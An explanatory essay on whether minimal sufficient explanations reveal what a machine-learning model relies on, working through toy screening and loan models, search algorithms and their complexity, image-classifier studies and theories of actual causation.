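# Do minimal sufficient explanations show what a model relies on?

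## What a minimal sufficient explanation is, and what "relies on" can mean

A minimal sufficient explanation is a small set of inputs that is enough on its own to determine a single output of a machine-learning model. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the explanation might consist of the applicant's income and one missed payment. With those two facts fixed, the model would refuse the loan whatever the rest of the form contained. Researchers in explainable AI have built many methods for finding such sets. Others apply the same idea inside a neural network, looking for a small group of its parts that can produce the output without the rest.

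If such a method returns two inputs out of fifty, those two would have been enough to produce the model's output, but they are not necessarily all the model used. Sufficient inputs and used inputs can differ even in a model simple enough to write on one line. This matters to auditors, who often want to know what a model ignores, such as whether a lending model ignores the applicant's gender. Someone who finds gender missing from a short explanation will easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model does not use it.

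### Sufficient, minimal and minimum-size sets

Much of the theory treats a model as a function from input variables, called features, to an output, and ignores what happens in between. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses the simplest version, in which every feature and the output are either true or false. In one of its examples, a college-admissions model admits Greg, who passed the entrance exam, has applied before, has work experience and does not have a high GPA. Passing the exam and having applied before would have been enough for admission, whatever his other features were. Passing the exam and having work experience would also have been enough.

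Let f be the model and x the input. A set S of features is sufficient for the output f(x) if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. Minimal sufficient sets are also called sufficient reasons, prime implicants and abductive explanations.

Testing whether a set of features S is sufficient requires interventions. An intervention sets one or more features to chosen values and leaves the others unchanged. The experimenter intervenes on the features outside S and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Trying every combination of values is often impossible, so a claim that S is sufficient needs to state which values the other features may take. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing methods by the values they consider. A robust sufficient set preserves the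 prediction for every assignment of values to the other features within some domain. A probabilistic one preserves it with at least a chosen probability when the other features are drawn at random from a distribution. A baseline one only has to preserve it when the other features take a single fixed reference value, such as the mask token that stands in for missing words when some language models are trained.

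One input can have several minimal sets of different sizes, as Fernandes and Rocha (2026) point out in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*. They reserve the term minimum-size for a set with the fewest members, which is always minimal too. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms subset-minimal and cardinally minimal. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), which studies small language models that search for minimal sets, accepts any minimal set as an exact answer and separately records how much larger it is than the smallest. Smaller sets are easier to inspect, and Bassan and colleagues note that researchers typically assume the smallest set makes the better interpretation.

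The same terms apply inside a network, with components in place of inputs. An ablation overwrites a component's activation, the values it passes to the rest of the network, to show what changes. Researchers usually use ablations to test a circuit, a subset of components that supposedly carries out some task. But a component has no natural "off" value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual substitutes: zero, which is arbitrary for the network; the component's average activation over other inputs; its activation on one other input; or a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss.

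The choice of substitute can matter far more for sufficiency than for removal. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) studies transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Replacing the components the method picked out broke predictions at rates within seven percentage points of each other under three substitutes. Keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 3% with values from another input. Part of the reason is that zeroing the rest of the network also removes the components that made the prediction less likely.

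### A screening model with four inputs

Take a model that checks documents for four yes-or-no features, D, B, C and E. It raises a flag when D is present, or when B and C are both present:

flag = D or (B and C)

E plays no part. Now a document arrives in which all four are present, and the flag goes up.

Suppose the range of alternatives is every combination of present and absent. Any set that contains D is sufficient, because D raises the flag whatever happens to the others. Any set that contains both B and C is also sufficient. Every other set lacks D and at least one of B and C, so an intervention can lower the flag by removing D and whichever of B or C is not in the set. Of the sixteen possible sets, ten are sufficient and six are not.

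Most of the ten sufficient sets contain members they don't need. We can always remove E. If a set contains D, we can remove everything else, which leaves {D}, and {D} is minimal because the empty set doesn't guarantee the output. If a set contains B and C but not D, we can reduce it to {B, C} but no further, because neither B nor C guarantees the output alone. So this output has exactly two minimal sufficient sets, {D} and {B, C}.

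A method that seeks the smallest sufficient set reports only {D}. The report is correct, since D is enough to raise the flag. But it omits B, C and E alike, so a reader can't tell from it that B and C could have raised the flag without D and that E could not.

Even this small result depends on the range of inputs considered. Suppose each feature occurs independently in 90% of documents. A random document then gets a flag with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 98.1%. Under a probabilistic definition with a 95% threshold, the empty set is sufficient, so the minimal explanation of the flag contains no features.

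### Three readings of "relies on"

Whether the model relied on B when it flagged this document depends on which of three things "relied on" means. *Dependence* means that the output would change if the feature alone were absent. *Contribution* means that the feature helped produce this particular output. *Reserve* means that the feature would maintain the output if something else were missing.

| Feature | Dependence | Contribution | Reserve |
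|---|---|---|---|
| D | No | Open | Yes, if B or C is missing |
| B | No | Open | Yes, if D is missing |
| C | No | Open | Yes, if D is missing |
| E | No | No | No |

B fails the dependence test because D still triggers the flag when B is removed. D also fails, because B and C still trigger the flag when D is removed. A procedure that removes one feature at a time and lists those that flip the decision would return an empty list here, even though something in the input clearly produced the flag.

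Many measurements nonetheless treat reliance as dependence. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a model's reliance on a variable as its error when that variable is scrambled divided by its ordinary error, so a value of 1 means no reliance. This measures dependence averaged over a dataset. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) scores single features on single outputs to check the reasons that language models give for their own decisions. The necessity score is the share of trials in which changing a feature changes the output. The sufficiency score is the share in which keeping the feature, while removing the other changeable information, preserves the output. When eight models and model settings recommended financial advisors to clients, the two scores ranked the features that the models had cited quite differently, with correlations between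 0.18 and 0.35. On the screening document, D would score 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency. B would score 0 on both, the same as E, because B can raise the flag only together with C and the test keeps one feature at a time.

Minimality guarantees that each unit in the set is necessary once everything outside the set has been removed, but not that the model depends on that unit when the whole input is present. D is necessary in the first sense, but removing it from the actual document changes nothing. *DD-CAM* (2026), a method for vision models, credits minimal sufficient explanations with "causal grounding since each unit is provably necessary", but the units are provably necessary only in that first sense. *MiSS* (2026), a method for three-dimensional scans, more carefully limits its guarantee to the chosen input, perturbation and threshold, and disclaims causal necessity beyond them.

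Contribution is harder to establish, because the rule relating inputs to outputs does not determine it. Three different programs could implement the screening model. One checks D first, raises the flag and stops, so on this document it never reads B or C. Another checks B and C first and never reads D. The third gives two points for D and one each for B and C, and raises the flag at two or more; here all three features count toward the total of four. The programs agree on all sixteen possible inputs, so no experiment that only changes inputs and observes the flag can tell them apart. To know whether B helped, one has to look at the computation and decide what counts as helping. Theories of actual causation offer formal tests for that.

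Reserve can be tested without looking inside the model. Removing D leaves the flag in place, but removing B as well clears it. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's admissions models accepts anyone with good grades who also passed the exam, is male or comes from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so her hometown made no difference to her admission. It still appears in one of her two minimal sufficient sets, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that one such appearance is enough to show that changing the feature would change the model's decision for some other input. For example, two women with good grades who failed the exam get different decisions if only one comes from a rich hometown. Similarly, removing B would clear the flag on a document that has B and C but not D.

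*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022), a paper on formal explanation, calls a feature necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, relevant if it belongs to at least one and irrelevant if it belongs to none. Necessity in this sense coincides with dependence. Relevance coincides with reserve in a rule like the screening model's, where the presence of a feature can only push towards the flag. D, B and C are relevant but not necessary, and E is irrelevant. The paper has no term for contribution, which its definitions could hardly capture because they refer only to inputs and outputs.

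*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls a piece of a network's weight matrix causally unimportant on an input if ablating it leaves the output unchanged, and also requires that ablating all the unimportant pieces together leave it unchanged. In the screening model, ablating any one of D, B and C leaves the output unchanged, but ablating all three changes it, so at least one of them has to count as important. The joint requirement does not determine which, since it allows either D alone to count as important, or B and C without D.

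An audit can test for one meaning of "relies on" and describe the result in words that suggest another. In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) trained a network to predict which technology workers seek mental-health treatment. They classed a decision as unbiased with respect to gender if at least one minimal sufficient set left gender out. By that test, 864 of 1,257 decisions (68.7%) were unbiased. This is an exact test of dependence. But when they extend it to the other features, they label the decisions that pass "non influenced", which also sounds like a claim about contribution. All four features would pass on the screening document, because {D} leaves out B, C and E, and {B, C} leaves out D.

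There is some evidence that people draw the wider conclusion. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail model that used race and gender, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three rule-based summaries that matched its predictions at least 97% of the time. Of the students who saw the model itself, 9.1% trusted it, as did 10% of those who saw a summary that included race and gender. Among those who saw the two summaries that omitted race and gender, 70% and 88% trusted the model, despite a warning that the explanations were only correlational. Each group had about ten people, and the summaries were not minimal sufficient sets, but the difference is very large.

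Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found a related effect with two models that made identical recommendations about people's occupations. Participants judged the system fairer when the explanation highlighted task-relevant words than when it highlighted gendered ones. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit model. The participants often filled gaps in an explanation with plausible assumptions of their own without noticing. A minimal sufficient set leaves a wide gap of this kind because it doesn't show whether a feature outside it was idle, like E, or able to take over, like B.

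## How explanation methods search for minimal sufficient inputs

Most methods that search for minimal sufficient inputs share one objective. For a model f, an input x and a candidate set of features S, write (x_S; z) for a mixed input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from a second input z. The aim is to

make S as small as possible while keeping f(x_S; z) = f(x).

The methods differ in which z they test and in how hard they work to make S small.

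### Filling in the missing features

In this notation, the robust, probabilistic and baseline sufficiency of the previous section become:

- Every value (robust): f(x_S; z) = f(x) for all z in some domain, which is a logical guarantee.
- Random values (probabilistic): Pr[f(x_S; z) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, the chosen threshold, when z comes from some distribution.
- A fixed baseline: f(x_S; b) = f(x) for a single input b, such as a black image. When Pawar and colleagues tested single client features in their advisor experiment, they replaced the other 17 with the word "unknown".

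A small loan model shows how much the results of these tests can differ. The model adds an applicant's points for income and savings, subtracts points for debt, and approves the loan if the total is at least 50. An applicant with 60 points for income, 20 for savings and 10 for debt has a total of 70 and gets the loan. Is {income} sufficient for this approval?

With a baseline of zero savings and zero debt, the total is 60, which is high enough for approval, so the subset is sufficient. If savings and debt can each take any value from 0 to 40, the worst case is 60 + 0 − 40 = 20, which is too low, so the subset is not sufficient. If each takes one of the values 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 at random, 19 of the 25 combinations (76%) lead to approval, so the subset is sufficient at a threshold of 75% but not at 90%.

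The only minimal set that passes the every-value test is {income, debt}, which guarantees a total of at least 50. Someone who reads the baseline explanation, {income}, would not learn that a larger debt could have caused the application to be rejected.

The baseline is misleading here because debt counts against approval, so blanking it out helps the applicant. In the screening model from the previous section, each feature can only push towards the flag. The worst case is therefore when all the other features are absent, so a set that passes the blank test also passes the every-value test. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses this property, called monotonicity, in its proofs about image classifiers, though real image classifiers have no obvious reason to be monotonic.

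For neural networks, researchers usually take "every value" to mean every value within a small distance ε of an omitted feature's actual value, because larger domains are harder to handle. The guarantee then covers slightly brighter or darker pixels, but not missing ones.

### The deletion algorithm

The simplest way to find a minimal set is to start with all the features and try removing each in turn. If the remaining features are still sufficient, the feature stays out. If the output can now change, it goes back in. Here is the algorithm on the screening document, where D alone or B and C together raise the flag, with the every-value test and two different orders:

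| Step | Order D, B, C, E | Order B, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop D: B and C still guarantee the flag | Drop B: D still guarantees the flag |
| 2 | Restore B: without it the flag can fall | Drop C: D still guarantees the flag |
| 3 | Restore C: without it the flag can fall | Restore D: without it the flag can fall |
| 4 | Drop E | Drop E |
| Result | {B, C} | {D} |

In 8 of the 24 possible orders, the search tries D before both B and C and returns {B, C}. In the other 16, it returns {D}. Both answers are correct, but a run that returns one doesn't show that the other exists.

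One pass is enough because, under the every-value test, adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. So if the algorithm had to restore a feature early on, that feature is still necessary after the set shrinks. With a baseline, adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. Suppose another applicant gets 60 points for income and 20 for savings, and loses 20 for debt. Against a baseline of zeros, {income} is sufficient with a total of 60, but {income, debt} is insufficient with a total of 40.

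### Why the smallest set is hard to find

The deletion algorithm needs only one test per feature, but it can miss the smallest set, as it did when it returned {B, C}. A method that guarantees the smallest set may have to consider a huge number of candidates, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added feature.

Bassan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find minimal sufficient inputs for every neural network with ReLU units, a standard building block, unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. The problem is NP-complete when missing features are set to a fixed baseline. It is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) with the every-value test, because checking even one candidate means ruling out every combination of missing feature values that might change the output, and the search has to check many candidates. With random values the problem is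 NP^PP-hard, and checking a candidate involves assessing how many combinations preserve the output.

Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard. When the features outside the set take baseline or random values, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the number of features and ε is any number above zero. For 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. These are worst-case results, and a heuristic may still do well on the networks people actually use, though it usually can't provide proof that its set is close to the smallest.

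Linear models avoid this problem because each missing feature can lower the score by at most a fixed amount. In the loan example, leaving out savings can lower the first applicant's score by up to 20 points, debt by 30 and income by 60. The score can drop by 20 points without changing the decision, so only savings can be left out. Fernandes and Rocha adapt an algorithm that uses this structure to find a minimum-size set in log-linear time, roughly the time it takes to sort the features. They also study linear models that give no decision when the score falls between two thresholds. To explain why the model gave no decision, the set has to keep the score between the thresholds. Their formulation of that problem is NP-hard, though solving it was fast on ten public datasets.

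### What the main methods guarantee

Prime-implicant and abductive explanations use the every-value test, so they come with a proof that the chosen inputs are sufficient. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced anchors, which are short rules that preserve the model's output with high probability. The method tests candidate rules on random samples, so it works on any model without access to its internals.

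Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed sufficient input subsets (SIS) in *What made you do this?*. An SIS is a set of features that keeps the model's confidence at or above a chosen threshold when every other feature is replaced by its average value. The search repeatedly removes the feature whose loss lowers confidence least until none are left, then adds features back in reverse order until confidence reaches the threshold. It removes every feature, rather than stopping when confidence first falls below the threshold, because confidence can fall and then recover as more features are removed.

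SIS then masks the set it has found and searches the remaining features for another, stopping when they can no longer reach the threshold. On the screening document it would return both {D} and {B, C}, though it can never return two sets that share a feature. Carter and colleagues conclude that the values responsible for the decision must lie somewhere in this collection. I think that conclusion is too strong for any model that adds up evidence, because the leftover features may have contributed to the decision even though they could not produce it by themselves.

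L2X and INVASE train a second network to choose the features, so explaining a new input takes one run of that network instead of a search. L2X chooses a number of features fixed in advance, while INVASE lets the number vary. Both train the network to choose features that predict the outcome well on average over the data, so the features chosen for a particular input may not be sufficient.

ReX is a method for explaining image classifications, based on the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's causal definition of explanation. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) describes how it works. ReX cuts the image into four parts, blanks out every combination of them and checks which combinations of visible parts keep the classification. It then splits the useful parts further and tests those. By default, it runs this whole process 20 times from different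 random cuts. Pixels that often appear in successful combinations get a high "responsibility" score. ReX then adds pixels to a blank image, from the highest score down, until the original classification returns. The resulting set of pixels is sufficient when the rest of the image is blank, but only approximately minimal.

The choice of baseline separates these causal explanations from abductive ones. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* proves that the two coincide if the causal explanation has to be sufficient in every possible context. In practice, the usual baseline is still a blank image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses one when it applies ReX to medical images. It also uses "complete" explanations, whose pixels are sufficient against the baseline and change the classification when removed from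 the original image. Complete explanations are generally larger than those that are only sufficient.

Sets that pass one test often fail another. Bassan and colleagues ran three existing methods on a network that reads handwritten digits and put the resulting sets through all three tests, with ε = 0.12 for the small changes:

| Method | Pixels kept | Pass: small changes | Pass: random values | Pass: all zeros |
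|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |

The small-changes test gives nearly the same results for a method that keeps 2% of the pixels as for one that keeps 40%. This is presumably because small changes rarely alter how the network classifies a digit, whichever pixels stay fixed.

### Training for short explanations, and proving them

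In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the search by training the network itself to supply a sufficient set, a technique they call sufficient subset training (SST). The network outputs its prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the set. During training, the network also processes a second version of the input in which the features outside the set have new values. The training penalizes wrong predictions, predictions that change on the second version, and large sets.

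The explanation then takes almost no time to compute. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photos in 1,000 classes, SST took about a ten-thousandth of a second per image, against 119 seconds for anchors and 262 for SIS. Its sets held 0.46% of the pixels on average, and 80.9% of the sets passed the small-changes test. SIS found even smaller sets (0.15%), of which 77.3% passed. SST also lowered the model's accuracy by 4.7%. On film reviews, with a mask token as the baseline, SST kept 29% of the text and passed 98.1% of the time, but SIS did about as well with 23%.

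SST has no proof for individual inputs, only these measured pass rates. Its prediction still comes from the first pass, in which the network sees the whole input, so features outside the set can contribute. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), which also trains a network to produce masks for images, states that its masks identify features that are sufficient for the prediction and are not meant to recover all those that contributed.

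In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) speed up proofs of sufficiency without changing the original network. They merge neurons that behave similarly to form a smaller, abstract network. For each class, this network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the correct class scores highest throughout these ranges, the set is also sufficient for the original network.

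If the ranges overlap, the set may still be sufficient, so the algorithm looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the counterexample holds there, the feature has to stay in the set. Otherwise, the abstract network is too crude, and the algorithm splits some merged neurons and tries again. In one of the paper's toy networks, fixing the third input is enough to keep class 2 ahead. With all three hidden neurons merged, class 1 could score from 4 to 28 and class 2 from 17 to 59, so the ranges overlap and the proof fails. With only two merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the proof succeeds.

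The method ends with the same minimal set as the deletion algorithm, so its result also depends on the order in which features are considered. It took 122 seconds per image instead of 208 on handwritten digits, and 10,235 seconds instead of 23,504 on traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, it narrowed the set to an average of 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard algorithm.

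Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also checked anchors and SIS. They proved that only 25% of the anchors and 22% of the SIS sets were sufficient on handwritten digits, and only 3% of the anchors and none of the SIS sets on small color photos. These rates are far below the roughly 98% in the table above, but the two papers use different networks and different tests. In the test behind the 98% figure, a set passed if an automated search found no counterexample, though such a search can miss one. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues required a proof, which a verifier that works with approximate ranges can fail to find even when the set is sufficient.

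### Classifiers that recognize 5% of a photo

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues applied SIS to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. For each photo, they kept the 5% of pixels that remained longest in the removal process and blanked out the rest. One type of network classified 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full photos, and its average confidence went up slightly. With 5% of pixels chosen at random, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. Four people who saw the selected pixels classified 19% of the images correctly.

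On ImageNet, the selected pixels often lay outside the object, for example on the plate and table around a pizza or the bamboo near a panda. Carter and colleagues called this overinterpretation and concluded that the networks base decisions on pixels that mean nothing to people. They also trained new networks on only the selected pixels of CIFAR-10 photos. These networks reached 95.0% accuracy on test photos reduced in the same way, so the selected pixels carry a real statistical signal.

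But a photo with 95% of its pixels missing is unlike anything the original networks saw in training, and their behavior on it may not reflect how they handle ordinary photos. The search also favors whatever pixels keep confidence high on such images. Some of the study's results fit this reading. Pixels selected with one network transferred poorly to others, and a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, recognized only 25.8% of the images. A cluster of pixels along the bottom edge came from the way the search broke ties. Carter and colleagues suggest a different reason for the poor transfer, which is that the photos contain many usable patterns and each network learns its own.

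Later work weakened the evidence from the retraining check. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, which showed the positions an explanation method had picked but no pixel values. The network still reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% with full images. The explanation method uses the whole photo to choose positions, so the positions themselves can reveal the class. The study tested gradient-based methods and not SIS, but the networks retrained in 2021 also learned from images whose missing pixels were filled with one fixed value, which makes the positions easy to identify. Rong and colleagues point to a similar finding about methods that learn to select features, such as L2X.

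Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) also found direct evidence that the blanks themselves affect a network's answers. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, they blacked out patches of ImageNet photos. A standard convolutional network shifted towards answers such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Answers mostly stayed the same for the vision transformer they tested, a type of network which processes an image as separate patches and can skip the missing ones. Training the convolutional network on half-masked images also made it more stable.

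The bias can also make a good set look insufficient. In an example from Sridhar, Xue and Wong's *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a model's correct prediction of "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible. They reduced the bias with a simple linear correction to the model's outputs.

Kelly and colleagues used ReX to repeat the search for small sets on 15 ImageNet models. The average set covered between 5% and 25% of the image, and larger models tended to have smaller sets. The researchers suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, but also that set size reflects how well a model handles unfamiliar images, so their results fit both readings. Sets were slightly larger for wrong classifications than for correct ones, the reverse of the 2021 result.

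None of these later experiments retested the 2021 pixel sets, so the question remains open. One test would be to alter the selected pixels and leave the rest of the photo intact. If the classification changed, that would show that the network depends on those pixels in that photo. Otherwise, the pixels might be irrelevant, or the rest of the photo might also be sufficient for the classification.

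## How theories of actual causation decide what caused an output

Actual causation is a relation between particular events, so it covers whether B helped to raise the flag on the screening document, but not general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions, usually to fix a case where an earlier definition gave the wrong answer. Many of these cases involve redundancy, where the outcome would have happened even without the cause.

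### Two rocks and a bottle

The simplest test is whether the outcome would have occurred without the suspected cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it matches dependence as described in the first section. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) traces most recent definitions to the philosopher David Lewis, who based a theory of causation on this kind of test in 1973.

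In the standard problem case, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. Both aim well, and the bottle shatters. The story has two versions.

In one version, a case of overdetermination, Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. The but-for test therefore counts neither throw as a cause, although the two throws together broke the bottle.

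In the other version, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle stood. The but-for test again finds no cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's hadn't. But a good definition should count only Suzy's throw as a cause, since Billy's rock never touched the bottle.

In both versions, the bottle breaks if at least one child throws, so a list of who throws and whether the bottle breaks is the same for both. The versions differ in what happens between the inputs and the outcome, as do the three programs that could implement the screening model.

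A defender of the but-for test can describe the outcome in more detail. The bottle would not have shattered *under Suzy's rock* without Suzy's throw. But the extra detail makes too many things count as causes. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, discusses a forest that heavy rain in April saves from burning in May, and that lightning burns down in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and there would have been no June fire, so the rain passes the test for "fire in June". Few people would say that the rain caused the forest fire. A more detailed outcome would also change the auditor's question, because an auditor who asks why a model raised a flag usually wants to know why it raised any flag.

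### A needed member of a sufficient set

Another repair is to test whether the suspected cause was necessary within some set of conditions rather than within the whole situation. The philosopher John Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or INUS condition. B is an INUS condition on the screening document. B and C together can raise the flag, but neither can alone, so B is an insufficient but necessary part of {B, C}. The set {B, C} is unnecessary because D would also raise the flag.

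The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a very similar test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without it. When the rocks hit at the same time, the set containing only Suzy's throw is sufficient and the empty set is not, so Suzy's throw passes, and Billy's passes for the same reason.

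Searching for minimal sufficient explanations amounts to applying this test to a model. By definition, every member of a minimal sufficient set is a needed member of a sufficient set. Under the every-value test, every needed member of a sufficient set also belongs to a minimal one. Suppose S is sufficient but stops being so without feature F. Any minimal sufficient set within S must then contain F. Otherwise, S without F would contain a sufficient set and would itself be sufficient, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

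So a feature passes the NESS test exactly when it appears in at least one minimal sufficient set, a condition Huang and colleagues call relevance. The flag therefore has three NESS causes (D, B and C), and a method that returns only {D} has found only one of them.

The same reasoning wrongly makes Billy's throw a cause when Suzy's rock arrives first. If Billy throws, the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does, so the set containing only Billy's throw is sufficient, and the empty set is not. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) attributes the problem to the word "sufficient", which the NESS test leaves undefined. In its example, Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon's bullet kills Victoria first. On a plain reading, the poison was still sufficient for Victoria's death.

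Wright requires sufficiency to follow causal laws whose conditions were all actually met. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes this requirement and formalizes it as a chain in which each event is a necessary member of a set that is directly sufficient for the next. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and only Suzy's hits it, her throw leads to her rock hitting the bottle, which leads to the shattering. A chain from Billy's throw would have to include his rock hitting the bottle, which never happened.

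The chain version also has a counterexample. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the bottle. A chain runs from Suzy's not throwing, through her rock not hitting and Billy's rock hitting, to the shattering, so her inaction would count as a cause, which Beckers calls unacceptable. The proposed repair, counterfactual NESS, also requires that some alternative to the suspected cause would not produce the outcome along the same path or any part of it. Suzy's inaction works through two variables, one for each rock. Had she thrown, the bottle would have shattered through one of those variables, so her inaction no longer counts as a cause.

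### Structural equations and the Halpern-Pearl definitions

Settling such cases precisely requires writing down the steps between cause and outcome. Most current definitions of actual causation do this with structural equations, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. A causal model consists of variables and an equation that computes each variable from others. Background factors outside the model, called the context, fix the starting values. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant, and the downstream variables are then recomputed from their own equations.

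For simultaneous rocks, one equation is enough:

shatters = Suzy throws or Billy throws

When Suzy's rock arrives first, the model needs variables for the hits:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and not Suzy hits

shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Halpern and Pearl's original definition, from 2001, applies the but-for test in altered circumstances. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle's shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. The definition also requires the suspected cause to produce the outcome in the altered circumstances even when variables along its own causal path are reset to their actual values. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, show how this requirement excludes Billy's throw, which would otherwise pass the same test. If Suzy had not thrown and "Billy hits" were set to its actual value, no, the bottle would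 survive Billy's throw, so his throw fails the requirement.

This definition counts some events as causes when they are not. In one counterexample, a prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. The first man loads the gun, the second doesn't fire it, and the third kills the prisoner. The original definition makes the loading a cause, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. The screening rule has the same structure when a document has D and B but not C. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 update no longer counts the loading as a cause, but other counterexamples followed. Adding variables or information about which events are normal can deal with most of them, but Halpern did not always find these repairs satisfactory.

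Halpern's modified definition, from 2015, is simpler. It still holds some variables fixed during the but-for test, but only at values they actually had. Those variables are the witnesses. A set of variables X with actual values x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X actually had the values x, and the outcome occurred.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set of witnesses W, such that the outcome does not occur when X takes the values x′ and W stays at its actual values.
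- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC2.

When there are no witnesses, AC2 is the but-for test applied to a set. AC3 rules out sets with irrelevant members, so "Suzy threw and sneezed" is not a cause.

When the rocks hit together, changing Suzy's throw does not save the bottle, even if Billy's throw is held fixed. Changing both throws saves it, so the only cause is the pair {Suzy throws, Billy throws}. Each throw is "part of a cause", which Halpern suggests is often what people mean by "cause" in ordinary language.

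When Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw is a cause by itself. If "Billy hits" is the witness, held at its actual value of no, and Suzy does not throw, then neither rock hits and the bottle survives. The matching test for Billy's throw would hold "Suzy hits" at no, but a witness must keep its actual value, and her rock did hit. Billy's throw also can't be part of a larger cause with Suzy's, because AC3 rules out any set that contains Suzy's throw and something else.

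In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) use a loan example to defend holding variables fixed, which they concede looks ad hoc at first. Gender affects the loan decision through salary and through how reliable the applicant seems. Someone who accepts the influence of salary and wants to measure it alone can hold perceived reliability fixed and change gender. The witness isolates one path in the same way for Suzy, though it can seem odd to imagine that she doesn't throw, Billy throws accurately, and his rock still misses an intact bottle.

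#### Causes of the flag

The flag on the screening document clears only if D and at least one of B and C are removed, so the causes under the modified definition are {D, B} and {D, C}. B, C and D are therefore each part of a cause, and E is not. The minimal sufficient sets, {D} and {B, C}, contain the same three features but group them differently.

This calculation uses only the four inputs and the flag. Adding the steps inside the program can change it:

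| Program | Causes among the inputs |
|---|---|
| Checks D first and stops if it is present | {D} |
| Checks B and C first and stops if both are present | {B} and {C} |
| Gives two points for D and one each for B and C, and flags at two | {D, B} and {D, C} |

In the program that checks D first, the check for B and C never succeeds, because it never runs. If we hold that fact fixed and remove D, the flag clears, so D is the cause, like Suzy's throw, and {B, C} is the backup, like Billy's. If the program checks for B and C first, {B, C} is the cause and D is the backup. In the program that adds points, all the evidence counts together, as when the rocks hit at once.

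The original and updated definitions treat each feature separately. If D had been absent, the flag would have depended on B, and restoring B would have raised it again, so B alone is a cause. Beckers analyzes the same rule with different letters and finds that all the main definitions count the feature in B's position as a cause, provided that being part of a cause is enough under the modified definition.

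#### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern use the original definition to assign each cause a degree of responsibility. This is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In a 6–5 victory, each winning voter gets 1, because switching that one vote would change the result. In an 11–0 victory, each voter gets 1/6, because five others would have to switch before the result depended on that voter.

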